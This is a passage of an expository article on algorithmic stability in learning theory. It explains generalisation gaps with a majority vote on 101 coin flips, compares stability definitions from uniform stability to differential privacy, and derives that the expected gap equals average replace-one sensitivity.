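# Sensitivity to single training examples and the generalisation error of learning rules

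## Learning rules, training error and the generalisation gap

Algorithmic stability is a topic in statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of how well programs that learn from examples perform on new ones. A learning procedure is stable if replacing one of its training examples changes the result only a little. A procedure whose result depends heavily on individual examples tends to overfit, meaning that it scores better on its training data than on new data, and theorems quantify the difference.

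The usual model starts from a probability distribution $D$ over possible examples. For a spam filter, an example is an email with its correct label. A *sample* $S=(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ consists of $n$ independent draws from $D$. A *learning rule* $A$ is any procedure that takes a sample and returns a *hypothesis*, which may be a classifier, a vector of parameters or a single number. A deterministic rule always returns the same hypothesis $A(S)$ for the same sample $S$. Many practical rules are random because they begin from random parameters or shuffle the data. In *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024) therefore treat a learning rule as a map from samples to probability distributions over hypotheses. A deterministic rule is the special case that puts all the probability on one hypothesis.

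A *loss* $\ell(h,z)$ measures how badly hypothesis $h$ does on example $z$. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Averaging the loss over the whole distribution gives the *population risk*, and averaging it over the sample gives the *empirical risk*, or training error:

$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D}\,\ell(h,Z),\qquad R_S(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(h,Z_i).$$

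Population risk is what matters in use, but nobody can compute it without knowing $D$. Training error is easy to compute. The *generalisation gap* is the difference between them,

$$\mathrm{gap}(h,S)=R(h)-R_S(h),$$

and a positive gap means that the hypothesis did better on its own training data than it will do on new data. A rule overfits when it fits accidents of the sample that new examples will not share.

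Authors use the term "generalization error" differently. Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, use it for the generalisation gap, which is the sense to keep in mind. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, use it for the population risk.

### The majority rule on 101 coin flips

The gap appears even in a very small learning problem. The sample is 101 flips of a fair coin, an odd number to rule out ties. The rule predicts whichever side came up more often, and the loss is the 0-1 loss.

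Only two hypotheses exist, "heads" and "tails", and both have a population risk of exactly 1/2, since nothing predicts a fair coin. The training error is the share of flips that landed on the minority side, which is at most 50/101, or about 0.495. So the training error is below the population risk for every possible sample. The gap equals the difference between the number of heads and the number of tails, without its sign, divided by 202. It runs from about 0.005 for a split of 51 to 50 up to 1/2 when all the flips agree. Its average over samples is

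$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{gap}=\binom{100}{50}\Big/2^{101}\approx 0.0398,$$

which puts the average training error at about 0.460.

A rule that predicts heads whatever the flips were has a gap equal to the number of heads minus the number of tails, divided by 202. This gap is positive for half of all samples and negative for the other half, and it averages to zero. Picking the side after seeing the flips leaves the size of the gap the same on any given sample, but makes it always positive.

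### Why the law of large numbers does not settle the matter

For a hypothesis $h$ chosen before anyone sees the data, the losses $\ell(h,Z_1),\dots,\ell(h,Z_n)$ are independent and each has mean $R(h)$. By the law of large numbers their average approaches $R(h)$ as $n$ grows. Hoeffding's inequality gives a rate when the loss lies between 0 and 1:

$$\Pr\big[R(h)-R_S(h)\ge t\big]\le e^{-2nt^2}.$$

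With 101 examples, the gap of such a hypothesis stays below 0.122 for at least 95% of samples.

None of this carries over automatically to $A(S)$. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives this caveat for bounds of this type. Each term $\ell(A(S),Z_i)$ depends on the entire sample because $A(S)$ does, so the terms are no longer independent and their expected value is no longer the population risk. In the coin example, a given training flip disagrees with the prediction with probability 0.460, compared with 0.5 for a new flip, because the training flip helped determine the prediction.

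The conclusion can still hold when the argument for it fails. The average gap of the majority rule, for example, shrinks roughly like $0.4/\sqrt n$. For other rules, the gap may not shrink at all. The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new point the label of the closest training point, and every training point is its own closest neighbour. Devroye and Wagner (1979), in *Distribution-Free Inequalities for the Deleted and Holdout Error Estimates*, point out that when the inputs have a continuous distribution, this rule has zero training error with probability one, whatever its true error. If the labels are coin flips, its gap is 1/2 however many training examples there are.

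Large neural networks can behave the same way. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes an experiment on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 training examples. After the experimenters replaced the labels with random ones, a standard network still reached zero training loss, but its test error rose to 90%, the error rate of guessing.

The classical answer is to count hypotheses. If a rule can only choose from a finite class $F$, the chance that some member of $F$ has a gap of $t$ or more is at most $|F|e^{-2nt^2}$. Hence, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of samples, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

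$$\mathrm{gap}(h,S)\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln|F|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

including the one that the rule happened to pick. For the majority rule $|F|=2$, and the bound at $\delta=0.05$ is 0.135. In fact about 95% of samples have a gap below 0.095, so the bound is respectable. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of how many labellings of a set of points a class can produce, extends the method to infinite classes. It works poorly for very rich ones. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that $d$ parameters stored at 64 bits each give at most $2^{64d}$ hypotheses. One CIFAR-10 network in Hardt and Recht's book has about 1.65 million parameters, and for that count the formula yields a bound of about 27 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

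Stability theory looks at the learning rule instead. Bousquet and Elisseeff seek a bound on the gap of the hypothesis that the rule returns, not on the largest gap in the class, since a rule may never return most of the class. This can help with the nearest-neighbour family, whose infinite VC dimension makes bounds based on that dimension useless, because a vote among many neighbours barely changes when one example does. Rules that share a class can also have very different gaps. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, cite convex problems in $d$ dimensions where some rules that minimise training error have a gap $\sqrt d$ times that of stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters a little after each example. However, stability theory ignores the form of the hypothesis. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*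 (2026) remarks that under the most common definition of stability, only the output's response to small changes in the training set matters.

### A small gap is not a low risk

A rule that ignores its data and always returns the same hypothesis $h_0$ has an expected gap of zero, because the training error of $h_0$ is an unbiased estimate of its risk. The rule is also insensitive to every training example, but it may be useless. A classifier that labels every CIFAR-10 picture "cat" has no expected gap and is wrong 90% of the time. The network with 1.65 million parameters, trained on the true labels without any explicit safeguard against overfitting, had a gap of about 0.14 but was a far better classifier. It made no errors on its training data and classified 85.75% of test pictures correctly.

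Population risk equals training error plus the generalisation gap, and only the gap needs a theorem to bound it. Kutin and Niyogi concede that bounding the gap does not make a rule good, but they defend the effort because anyone can check the training error directly.

*Excess risk* compares a hypothesis with the best that its class $H$ has to offer, $R(h)-\inf_{h'\in H}R(h')$. It splits into three terms:

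$$\mathrm{gap}(h,S)+\Big[R_S(h)-\inf_{h'}R_S(h')\Big]+\Big[\inf_{h'}R_S(h')-\inf_{h'}R(h')\Big].$$

The first bracket measures how far the rule's training error is above the lowest possible. The second bracket is never positive on average, because the hypothesis that best fits the sample has a training error no higher than that of the hypothesis that is best overall. A rule that minimises training error well and has a small expected gap therefore has a small expected excess risk. The converse is false, since the majority rule has zero excess risk, because no prediction has an error below 1/2, but a positive gap on every sample. For this rule, the gap and the second bracket cancel exactly in the sum.

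### On average, or for almost every sample

Two kinds of guarantee appear in the literature, and it is easy to read more into the weaker one than it contains. A guarantee in expectation bounds $\mathbb{E}_S[\mathrm{gap}(A(S),S)]$, the average over all the samples that might have turned up. A high-probability bound has the form

$$\Pr_S\big[\mathrm{gap}(A(S),S)\ge\varepsilon\big]\le\delta,$$

and so covers all but a fraction $\delta$ of samples. Someone who trains once, on one sample, would rather have the high-probability bound.

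A learning rule can have an expected gap of zero and still have a large gap on every sample. Suppose the inputs are continuous, the labels are coin flips, and the rule memorises the sample. On the training points, it returns the memorised labels if the first label is heads and the opposite labels if the first is tails. On new points, it always predicts heads. Its risk is 1/2 and its training error is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its gap is either $+1/2$ or $-1/2$ and averages to zero.

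Because of this cancellation, as Feldman and Vondrak observe, Markov's inequality cannot convert a bound on the expected gap into a bound for most samples. The inequality applies only to quantities that are never negative. The gap of the majority rule is never negative, so the inequality does apply there, but it gives a weak bound. The average gap of 0.0398 implies that at most 38% of samples have a gap above 0.1, while the true figure is 4.6%.

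When a learning rule is random, a high-probability statement may concern either the average hypothesis the rule would return on a given sample or the single hypothesis it did return.

### Two ways to compare distributions

A random rule returns a distribution over hypotheses, so measuring its sensitivity means measuring how far apart two distributions are. Suppose a rule returns "heads" with probability 3/4 on one sample and 1/2 on another, and call these distributions $P$ and $Q$.

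*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_E\,\{P(E)-Q(E)\}=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

Here the total variation equals 1/4, and it always lies between 0 and 1. If a fair coin chooses between $P$ and $Q$ and an observer sees one outcome drawn from the chosen distribution, the observer's best guess about which was chosen is wrong with probability $(1-\mathrm{TV})/2$, which is 3/8 in this case. For any loss between 0 and 1, the expected losses under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$.

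*KL divergence*, or relative entropy, is the expected log-ratio of the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the distributions agree, and the order matters. In the example, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)\approx0.131$ while $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\approx0.144$. If $P$ instead returns heads every time, $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)=\ln2\approx0.69$, but $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$ is infinite. This is because a single tail rules out a two-headed coin, while a run of heads never completely rules out a fair one. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues explain the same effect with a loaded die. By Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, the total variation distance must be small if the KL divergence is small in either direction.

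For deterministic rules, total variation distance and KL divergence show whether the output changes, but not by how much. For example, changing one head to a tail in a sample of 51 heads and 50 tails makes the majority rule switch its answer. The two output distributions then have total variation distance 1 and infinite KL divergence, as they would for any two different hypotheses, however similar.

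### Origins

The early results concerned error estimates for nearest-neighbour methods. Rogers and Wagner (1978), in *A Finite Sample Distribution-Free Performance Bound for Local Discrimination Rules*, studied rules whose decision depends only on the $k$ closest examples. They compared the true error with the leave-one-out estimate, which scores each example with a hypothesis trained on the others, and showed that the mean squared difference is at most a constant divided by $n$, whatever the data distribution. (According to *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (2020), Vapnik and Chervonenkis used stability even earlier, in their 1974 analysis of support vector machines.) Devroye and Wagner then obtained bounds for the same local rules in which the probability of a large discrepancy falls exponentially with $n$. Their companion article, *Distribution-Free Performance Bounds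 for Potential Function Rules* (1979), uses a majority vote over coin-flip labels to show how leave-one-out can fail. If exactly half of an even number of labels are heads, removing any one of them leaves its side in the minority, so the estimated error is 1 when the true error is 1/2. With 100 flips this happens about 8% of the time. Bousquet and Elisseeff generalised the approach in 2002. They introduced uniform stability, a cap on how much one training example can change the loss on any example, and derived high-probability bounds from it for a wide family of methods. Those bounds exceeded the corresponding bound on the expected gap by a factor of order $\sqrt n$. Later work reduced the excess to a factor of $\log n$, which *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026) removed.

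## Ways to define sensitivity to one training example

Replacing one flip at random rarely changes the majority rule's prediction. The prediction changes only if the other 100 flips split 50–50, which has probability 0.0796, and the new flip differs from the old one, which happens half the time. The probability of a change is therefore 0.0398. But if the sample has 51 heads and 50 tails, turning a head into a tail always changes the prediction. The majority rule's sensitivity is therefore close to the minimum under definitions that average over random samples and replacements, but at the maximum under definitions that use the worst case.

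Definitions of sensitivity to one training example differ in three ways. Each compares either the loss at a test point, the fitted parameters or the whole distribution of outputs. The distance used for that comparison also varies. Finally, definitions differ in which variables (the sample, the position of the changed example, its replacement and the test point) are averaged over and which are taken at their worst case.

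In the formulas below, $S^{(i)}$ is the sample $S$ with its $i$-th example $Z_i$ replaced by $Z_i'$, and $S^{\setminus i}$ is $S$ with $Z_i$ removed, which leaves $n-1$ examples. $Z$ is a test example from outside the sample. Wherever a formula takes an average, $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$, $Z_i'$ and $Z$ are independent draws from $D$. Two samples are neighbours if they have the same size and differ in exactly one example.

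### Change in the loss

*Uniform stability* takes everything at its worst:

$$\gamma=\sup_{S,\,i,\,z_i',\,z}\big|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z)\big|.$$

This formula does not involve the data distribution $D$, so a value of $\gamma$ holds for any $D$. For the majority rule, $\gamma=1$ because of the samples with 51 flips on one side.

*Hypothesis stability* averages over the sample and the test point. A rule has hypothesis stability $\beta$ if, for every position $i$,

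$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\ell(A(S),Z)-\ell(A(S^{\setminus i}),Z)\big|\le\beta.$$

Bousquet and Elisseeff state this definition for a deleted example. If an example is replaced instead, the majority rule's sensitivity is 0.0398, because a changed prediction changes the loss by 1 on every test flip.

The largest change in loss can be much greater than the average change, even when both are taken over the test point alone. Kutin and Niyogi describe a rule that learns a cut-off on the interval from 0 to 1, where inputs above the true cut-off have label $+1$ and the rest $-1$. The rule places its own cut-off between the largest input labelled $-1$ and the smallest labelled $+1$, at a fraction of the way equal to the average of all the inputs. Changing any example shifts the cut-off slightly. The predicted label changes for test points between the old and new cut-offs, so the largest change in loss is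 1, but a fresh test point will seldom fall there.

It also matters whether the test point is fresh. *Pointwise hypothesis stability* measures the change on the very example that leaves the sample:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big|\ell(A(S),Z_i)-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i)\big|\le\beta.$$

A rule can be very stable at fresh points and still memorise its data, so good hypothesis stability does not guarantee good pointwise hypothesis stability. The nearest-neighbour rule is an example. *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms* (Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2005) shows that its hypothesis stability is at most $1/n$, because each fresh test point has one nearest neighbour in the sample, and by symmetry the deleted example is that neighbour with probability $1/n$. But if the labels are coin flips, the rule is always right about $Z_i$ when $Z_i$ is in the sample and wrong half the time when it is deleted, so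 its pointwise hypothesis stability and its generalisation gap are both $1/2$.

Dropping the absolute value gives the *average replace-one sensitivity*, which many authors call on-average stability:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big[\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i)-\ell(A(S),Z_i)\big].$$

Increases and decreases in the loss can now cancel, but they don't for the majority rule. Whenever replacing a flip changes the rule's prediction, the replaced flip matched the old prediction and doesn't match the new one, so the loss on it increases. The value is again 0.0398, which is also the rule's average gap. The next section derives this equality for all learning rules.

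*Error stability* compares the two population risks. Bousquet and Elisseeff require

$$\big|R(A(S))-R(A(S^{\setminus i}))\big|\le\beta\quad\text{for every }S\text{ and }i.$$

Error stability alone gives almost no information about overfitting. The majority rule has error stability 0 because both of its possible predictions have the same risk, yet its gap is positive. Kutin and Niyogi construct a more extreme case, a rule that returns the label of the nearest training input if that input lies within a tiny distance $d$, and $+1$ everywhere else. Suppose there are 100 examples with inputs spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, half of all labels are $-1$, and $d=10^{-6}$. Replacing one example then changes the risk by at most $4\times10^{-6}$, but the training error is zero and the gap is at least 0.4998.

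Some definitions sit between the extremes. *Data-dependent uniform stability*, as Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, write it, averages over the sample but keeps the worst position, replacement and test point:

$$\sup_{i,\,z_i',\,z}\mathbb{E}_S\big|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),z)\big|.$$

For the majority rule this is 0.0398, so averaging over the sample is enough to produce the whole drop from 1. Kutin and Niyogi's *weak hypothesis stability* $(\beta,\delta)$ instead requires that, for all but a fraction $\delta$ of random samples and replacements, the loss changes by at most $\beta$ at every test point. The majority rule satisfies the definition with $\beta=0$ and $\delta=0.0398$. This $\delta$ falls only like $0.4/\sqrt n$, whereas Kutin and Niyogi mainly study rules for which $\delta$ falls exponentially.

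Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker also define versions for the sample at hand, because software can check those even when $D$ is unknown. The worst change in the majority rule's loss is 1 on the 15.8% of samples that split 51 to 50, and 0 on all the others. They point out that the value from one sample does not bound the expected gap, because other samples may behave differently.

### Why a stable yes-or-no classifier must be constant

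Suppose a deterministic rule returns classifiers that predict either $+1$ or $-1$, scored by the 0-1 loss. Kutin and Niyogi observe that if the rule has uniform stability below 1, it must return the same classifier for every sample of a given size.

At any test example, the losses of two such classifiers are either equal or differ by exactly 1. If $\gamma<1$, classifiers trained on neighbouring samples must have equal losses at every test example, so they make the same predictions everywhere. Replacing at most $n$ examples, one at a time, turns any sample into any other without changing the classifier.

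Uniform stability is therefore useless for deterministic yes-or-no classifiers when it is applied directly to their labels. This includes any rule that picks the classifier with the lowest training error from a finite list, unless it always picks the same one. One way around this is to analyse the real-valued score that many classifiers compute before they round it to a label, as Bousquet and Elisseeff do. If the rule returns the share of heads among the 101 flips and the loss is the distance between that share and the outcome (1 for heads, 0 for tails), replacing one flip changes the loss by at most 1/101. Rounding the share to 0 or 1 gives the majority rule again, and $\gamma$ returns to 1.

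The other way is to randomise the prediction. If a rule predicts heads with probability equal to the share of heads, changing one training example moves its expected 0-1 loss by at most 1/101. Its uniform stability is therefore also 1/101 if the definition compares expected losses.

### Change in the parameters

Many learning rules return a vector of parameters, and it is often easier to track how far that vector moves than how much the loss changes. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) introduces *on-average model stability*, here called on-average parameter stability, in two versions:

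$$\mathbb{E}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|A(S)-A(S^{(i)})\big\|\le\varepsilon,\qquad \mathbb{E}\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\|A(S)-A(S^{(i)})\big\|^2\le\varepsilon^2.$$

The averages run over the sample, the replacements, the position and any randomness in the rule. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (2026) uses this notion alongside uniform stability and calls it the weaker of the two because of this averaging. The two notions measure different things, so the comparison needs some care.

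A bound on the change in parameters gives a bound on the change in loss if the loss is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most $G$ for each unit of distance between parameter vectors. On-average parameter stability $\varepsilon$ then limits the average change in loss to $G\varepsilon$ at any test point, whether fresh or from the sample. The squared version does not need $G$ when the loss is smooth and never negative, because the slope of such a loss is small wherever the loss is small. The resulting bound on the generalisation gap is tighter when the rule finds parameters with low risk.

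A small change in a model's predictions does not imply a small change in its parameters. For example, swapping two hidden units of a neural network, together with their connections, can change the parameters a lot without changing any prediction.

### Change in the output distribution

The broadest comparison looks at everything the rule might return. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, define three versions, each of which must hold for every pair of neighbouring samples $S$ and $S'$. A rule is *$\varepsilon$-TV-stable* if

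$$\mathrm{TV}\big(A(S),A(S')\big)\le\varepsilon,$$

*$\varepsilon$-KL-stable* if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(A(S)\,\|\,A(S')\big)\le2\varepsilon^2,$$

and *$(\varepsilon,\delta)$-max-KL-stable* if, for every set $E$ of hypotheses,

$$\Pr[A(S)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(S')\in E]+\delta.$$

Max-KL-stability is the condition better known as differential privacy. (Variational information and mutual information, which later sections use, compare the output distribution on one sample with its average over all samples, so they do not involve neighbours.)

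These measures differ for a randomised vote that predicts heads with probability $(k+1)/103$ when the sample has $k$ heads. Replacing one example changes $k$ by at most 1, so the total variation distance is at most 1/103, or about 0.0097. The KL divergence is largest, at 0.0038, for a sample with one head against a sample with none, which corresponds to $\varepsilon\approx0.044$. Going from no heads to one also doubles the probability of predicting heads, from 1/103 to 2/103, so max-KL-stability with $\delta=0$ requires $\varepsilon=\ln2\approx0.69$.

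Now let the probability of heads be exactly $k/101$. The total variation distance hardly changes, but the rule can no longer predict heads from a sample without heads, whereas it still can from a sample with one head. The KL divergence is then infinite, and max-KL-stability requires $\delta$ to be at least 1/101 however large $\varepsilon$ is. These two measures can depend entirely on rare outputs, which have little effect on total variation distance.

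TV-stability is equivalent to uniform stability for all losses between 0 and 1 at once, if uniform stability compares expected losses. Total variation distance bounds the change in any such expected loss. Conversely, if a loss equals 1 for hypotheses in a set $E$ and 0 for the rest, its expected value is the probability of $E$, so uniform stability bounds the change in that probability.

This strength also means that all three properties are preserved under *post-processing*, as Bassily and colleagues note. Any further computation on the output that does not use the data again leaves the rule as stable as before. Uniform stability for a single loss can be lost this way, as rounding the share of heads showed.

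A deterministic rule's outputs on two fixed neighbouring samples are always at total variation distance 0 or 1. Every deterministic rule that ever responds to a single replacement therefore has the worst possible TV-stability. Averaging the distance over random samples and replacements gives the probability that the output changes, which is more informative but still ignores the size of the change. The majority rule's output changes with probability 0.0398, while the share of heads changes with probability 1/2, because it changes whenever the new flip differs from the old one. The share of heads is therefore over twelve times as sensitive as the majority vote by average total variation distance, but 101 times less sensitive by uniform stability, each with its own loss.

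### Averaging over which example is missing

Varma and Yoshida (2019), in *Average Sensitivity of Graph Algorithms*, define a related measure, motivated by the fact that people who analyse a large network rarely have all of it. For instance, users of a social network do not always record their friendships. The measure is how much an algorithm's output changes on average when a random connection is removed. If the output is a set of connections, they count the connections that appear in only one of the two outputs. For randomised algorithms they use the earth mover's distance, which is the smallest expected value of this count over all ways of pairing the outputs of the runs with and without the connection.

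Two algorithms that solve the same problem can differ greatly in average sensitivity. Kruskal's and Prim's algorithms both find the set of connections with the lowest total weight that links up a network. On a network with $n$ points and $m$ connections, the average sensitivity of Kruskal's algorithm is of order $n/m$, while that of Prim's can reach order $m$ with a natural rule for breaking ties. For some problems, every algorithm has high average sensitivity. One example is finding the shortest path between opposite points of a ring, where both halves of the ring are shortest paths. A connection removed at random has an even chance of lying on the half the algorithm chose, and the algorithm must then switch to the other half.

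Varma and Yoshida mention a version with total variation distance, and Dong and Yoshida (2023), in *A Batch-to-Online Transformation under Random-Order Model*, apply it to learning. A rule has *average sensitivity* at most $\beta(n)$ if, for every sample $S$ of size $n$,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{TV}\big(A(S),A(S^{\setminus i})\big)\le\beta(n).$$

The definition averages only over the position of the deleted example and allows the sample to be the worst possible. Dong and Yoshida need this combination because they study data that an adversary chooses but that arrive in random order. Sakaue and Yoshida (2026) keep the definition in *From Average Sensitivity to Small-Loss Regret Bounds under Random-Order Model* and remark that it is generally less restrictive than differential privacy.

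Deleting a flip can leave the majority rule with a tie, so suppose it breaks ties with a fair coin. On a sample of 51 heads and 50 tails, 51 of the 101 possible deletions cause a tie and move the output distribution by 1/2, so the average change is about 0.252. With a larger margin, no deletion changes the output. Taking the worst sample but averaging over positions therefore lowers the majority rule's score from the worst possible value to about a quarter of it.

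### Replacing an example or deleting it

Authors switch freely between deleting an example and replacing it. Bousquet and Elisseeff define uniform stability by deletion. If deleting any example changes the loss by at most $\beta$, then replacing one changes it by at most $2\beta$, because deleting the $i$-th example from either $S$ or $S^{(i)}$ leaves the same smaller sample $S^{\setminus i}$. The majority rule, with ties broken by a coin flip, reaches this factor of 2. Deleting a head from 51 heads and 50 tails changes the expected loss by 1/2, and replacing that head with a tail changes it by 1.

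Insensitivity to replacing an example does not imply insensitivity to deleting one. For example, a rule that predicts heads when the sample size is odd and tails when it is even never changes its prediction when an example is replaced, but always does when one is deleted. Deletion both removes a particular example and changes the sample size, and only the first effect has to do with fitting the data.

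This distinction has caused at least one error. Bousquet and Elisseeff originally defined pointwise hypothesis stability by deletion and used it to bound the gap. In 2004, Poggio and co-authors pointed out that the comparison must involve samples of equal size, and Elisseeff and colleagues later replaced the deletion definition with the version given above.

### The same seed or the whole distribution

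A random rule can give different answers on two runs even if the data stay the same. To keep this noise out of the comparison, Elisseeff and colleagues write the rule as a function $A(S;r)$ of the sample and a random seed $r$ that does not depend on the data. The seed might set the initial weights of a neural network, or list the positions from which a method draws a random subsample. Their *random hypothesis stability* uses the same seed on both sides:

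$$\mathbb{E}_{S,Z,r}\big|\ell(A(S;r),Z)-\ell(A(S^{\setminus i};r),Z)\big|\le\beta.$$

Elisseeff and colleagues leave an empty slot where an example is removed, so that the same random seed works for both sample sizes. They reject using a fresh seed for each run because it adds instability that the data did not cause. For example, if a rule ignores the training data and predicts by tossing a fair coin, its two runs disagree half the time with fresh seeds but never with a shared seed.

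Proofs about stochastic gradient descent, which here picks a random training example at each step, rely on giving the two runs being compared the same random seed. *Boosting the Confidence of Generalization for $L_2$-Stable Randomized Learning Algorithms* (2022) uses the same sequence of positions for runs on two neighbouring samples. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, a step on an example that both samples contain never moves the two parameter vectors further apart. The distance can grow only at steps that pick the one position where the samples differ. *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond* (2022) uses the same approach when one example is deleted, and the run on the smaller sample makes no update at steps that pick the missing example.

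A shared seed can also exaggerate the sensitivity. Suppose a rule tosses a fair coin, predicts the result if the sample contains an even number of heads, and predicts the opposite side otherwise. With a shared seed, replacing any head in the sample with a tail changes the prediction. But the prediction is equally likely to be heads or tails for every sample, so its distribution does not depend on the data and the expected gap is zero.

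For uniform stability, Elisseeff and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging over the seed before they take the absolute value:

$$\sup_{S,\,i,\,z}\big|\mathbb{E}_r\,\ell(A(S;r),z)-\mathbb{E}_r\,\ell(A(S^{\setminus i};r),z)\big|\le\beta.$$

The total variation distance between a rule's output distributions on the two training sets depends only on those distributions, not on how the rule turns seeds into hypotheses. However two runs share randomness, the probability that they return different hypotheses is at least this distance, and the best way of sharing makes the two equal. If both runs use the same seed, that probability is therefore an upper bound on the distance, though it may not be close. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker fix one seed in advance and treat the rule as deterministic, which makes the sensitivity easier to compute but ties the result to that seed.

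### Which definitions imply which

The table lists the definitions roughly from strongest to weakest. All except average sensitivity are stated for replacing one training example. If the rule is random, the definitions compare expected losses. The last column gives each definition's value for the majority rule on 101 flips.

| Definition | What it compares | Worst case over | Implies | Majority rule |
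|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-KL-stability, $\delta=0$, $\varepsilon\le1$ | output distributions, by ratio of probabilities | sample, position, replacement | KL-stability with the same $\varepsilon$ | infinite |
| KL-stability | output distributions, by KL divergence | sample, position, replacement | TV-stability with the same $\varepsilon$, by Pinsker's inequality | infinite |
| TV-stability | output distributions, by total variation | sample, position, replacement | uniform stability for every loss in $[0,1]$; if by deletion, average sensitivity | 1 |
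| Uniform stability | loss at a test point | sample, position, replacement, test point | pointwise hypothesis, hypothesis and error stability | 1 |
| Average sensitivity | output distributions, by total variation | sample | hypothesis stability for losses in $[0,1]$, averaged over positions | 0.252 |
| On-average parameter stability | parameters, by distance | nothing | pointwise hypothesis and hypothesis stability for Lipschitz losses, averaged over positions | 0.0398 |
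| Pointwise hypothesis stability | loss at the outgoing example | position | hypothesis stability with $2\beta$; average replace-one sensitivity | 0.0398 |
| Hypothesis stability | loss at a fresh example | position | error stability on average over samples | 0.0398 |
| Average replace-one sensitivity | signed change in loss at the outgoing example | position | none of the others | 0.0398 |
| Error stability | population risks | sample, position, replacement | none of the others | 0 |

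Bassily and colleagues put the factor 2 into their definition of KL-stability so that Pinsker's inequality gives TV-stability with the same $\varepsilon$. If $\delta$ is positive and $\varepsilon\le1$, max-KL-stability still implies TV-stability, but with parameter $2\varepsilon+\delta$ instead of $\varepsilon$.

Pointwise hypothesis stability implies hypothesis stability, though less obviously, since the first concerns the loss at the replaced example and the second the loss at a fresh one. Kutin and Niyogi, using their own version of these notions, compare the hypotheses from $S$ and $S^{(i)}$ at a fresh example $Z$ by putting $Z$ into position $i$ of both samples. This produces the same third sample in both cases, and pointwise stability limits the average difference in loss at $Z$ between its hypothesis and each of the original two. The converse is false, since the nearest-neighbour rule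 has hypothesis stability but not pointwise hypothesis stability.

Bousquet and Elisseeff also state that hypothesis stability implies error stability, but this is not quite right under their definitions. Their error stability must hold for every sample, and a bound on an average cannot guarantee that. The majority rule applied to 101 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is a counterexample. A random replacement changes the prediction with probability of about $10^{-24}$, so the hypothesis stability is excellent. But if the sample has 51 heads and 50 tails, replacing a head with a tail raises the risk from 0.1 to 0.9. The implication holds if error stability is also averaged over samples.

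## Why the expected generalisation gap equals average sensitivity

Average replace-one sensitivity implies none of the other definitions in the table, yet it equals the expected generalisation gap exactly, for every learning rule. For position $i$ in the sample, write it as

$$s_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i)-\ell(A(S),Z_i)\big].$$

The identity is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{gap}(A(S),S)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i.$$

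### The derivation

The population risk is the expected loss on a fresh example, and the replacement $Z_i'$ is a fresh example as far as $A(S)$ is concerned, because it is independent of $S$. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\,R(A(S))=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S),Z_i').$$

Now exchange the names of $Z_i$ and $Z_i'$. Both are independent draws from $D$, so the exchange leaves their joint distribution with the other examples unchanged, and no expected value can change either. It turns $S$ into $S^{(i)}$ and the test example $Z_i'$ into $Z_i$:

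$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S),Z_i')=\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i).$$

This holds for every position $i$, so the expected population risk also equals the average of the right-hand side over $i$. The expected training error is by definition the average of $\mathbb{E}\,\ell(A(S),Z_i)$ over $i$. Subtracting one average from the other gives the identity.

Both terms of $s_i$ test the rule on the same example $Z_i$, which belongs to the training sample in one term and not in the other. The expected gap is therefore the average amount by which an example's presence in the sample lowers the loss on that example. (Researchers who measure memorisation estimate this amount for individual examples.) Hardt and Recht read the identity in the same way, as a comparison of seen and unseen examples, but they test on the incoming example:

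$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S),Z_i')-\ell(A(S^{(i)}),Z_i')\big].$$

Exchanging the names again shows that this equals $s_i$.

If the rule does not depend on the order of its examples, all the $s_i$ are equal and the average can be replaced by the value at any one position, which is how Bousquet and Elisseeff state the result. Otherwise the $s_i$ can differ, and the average must be taken over all positions. For example, a rule that predicts the result of the first of 101 fair coin flips has $s_1=1/2$ and every other $s_i=0$, so its expected gap is $1/202$, or about 0.005.

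### What the identity assumes

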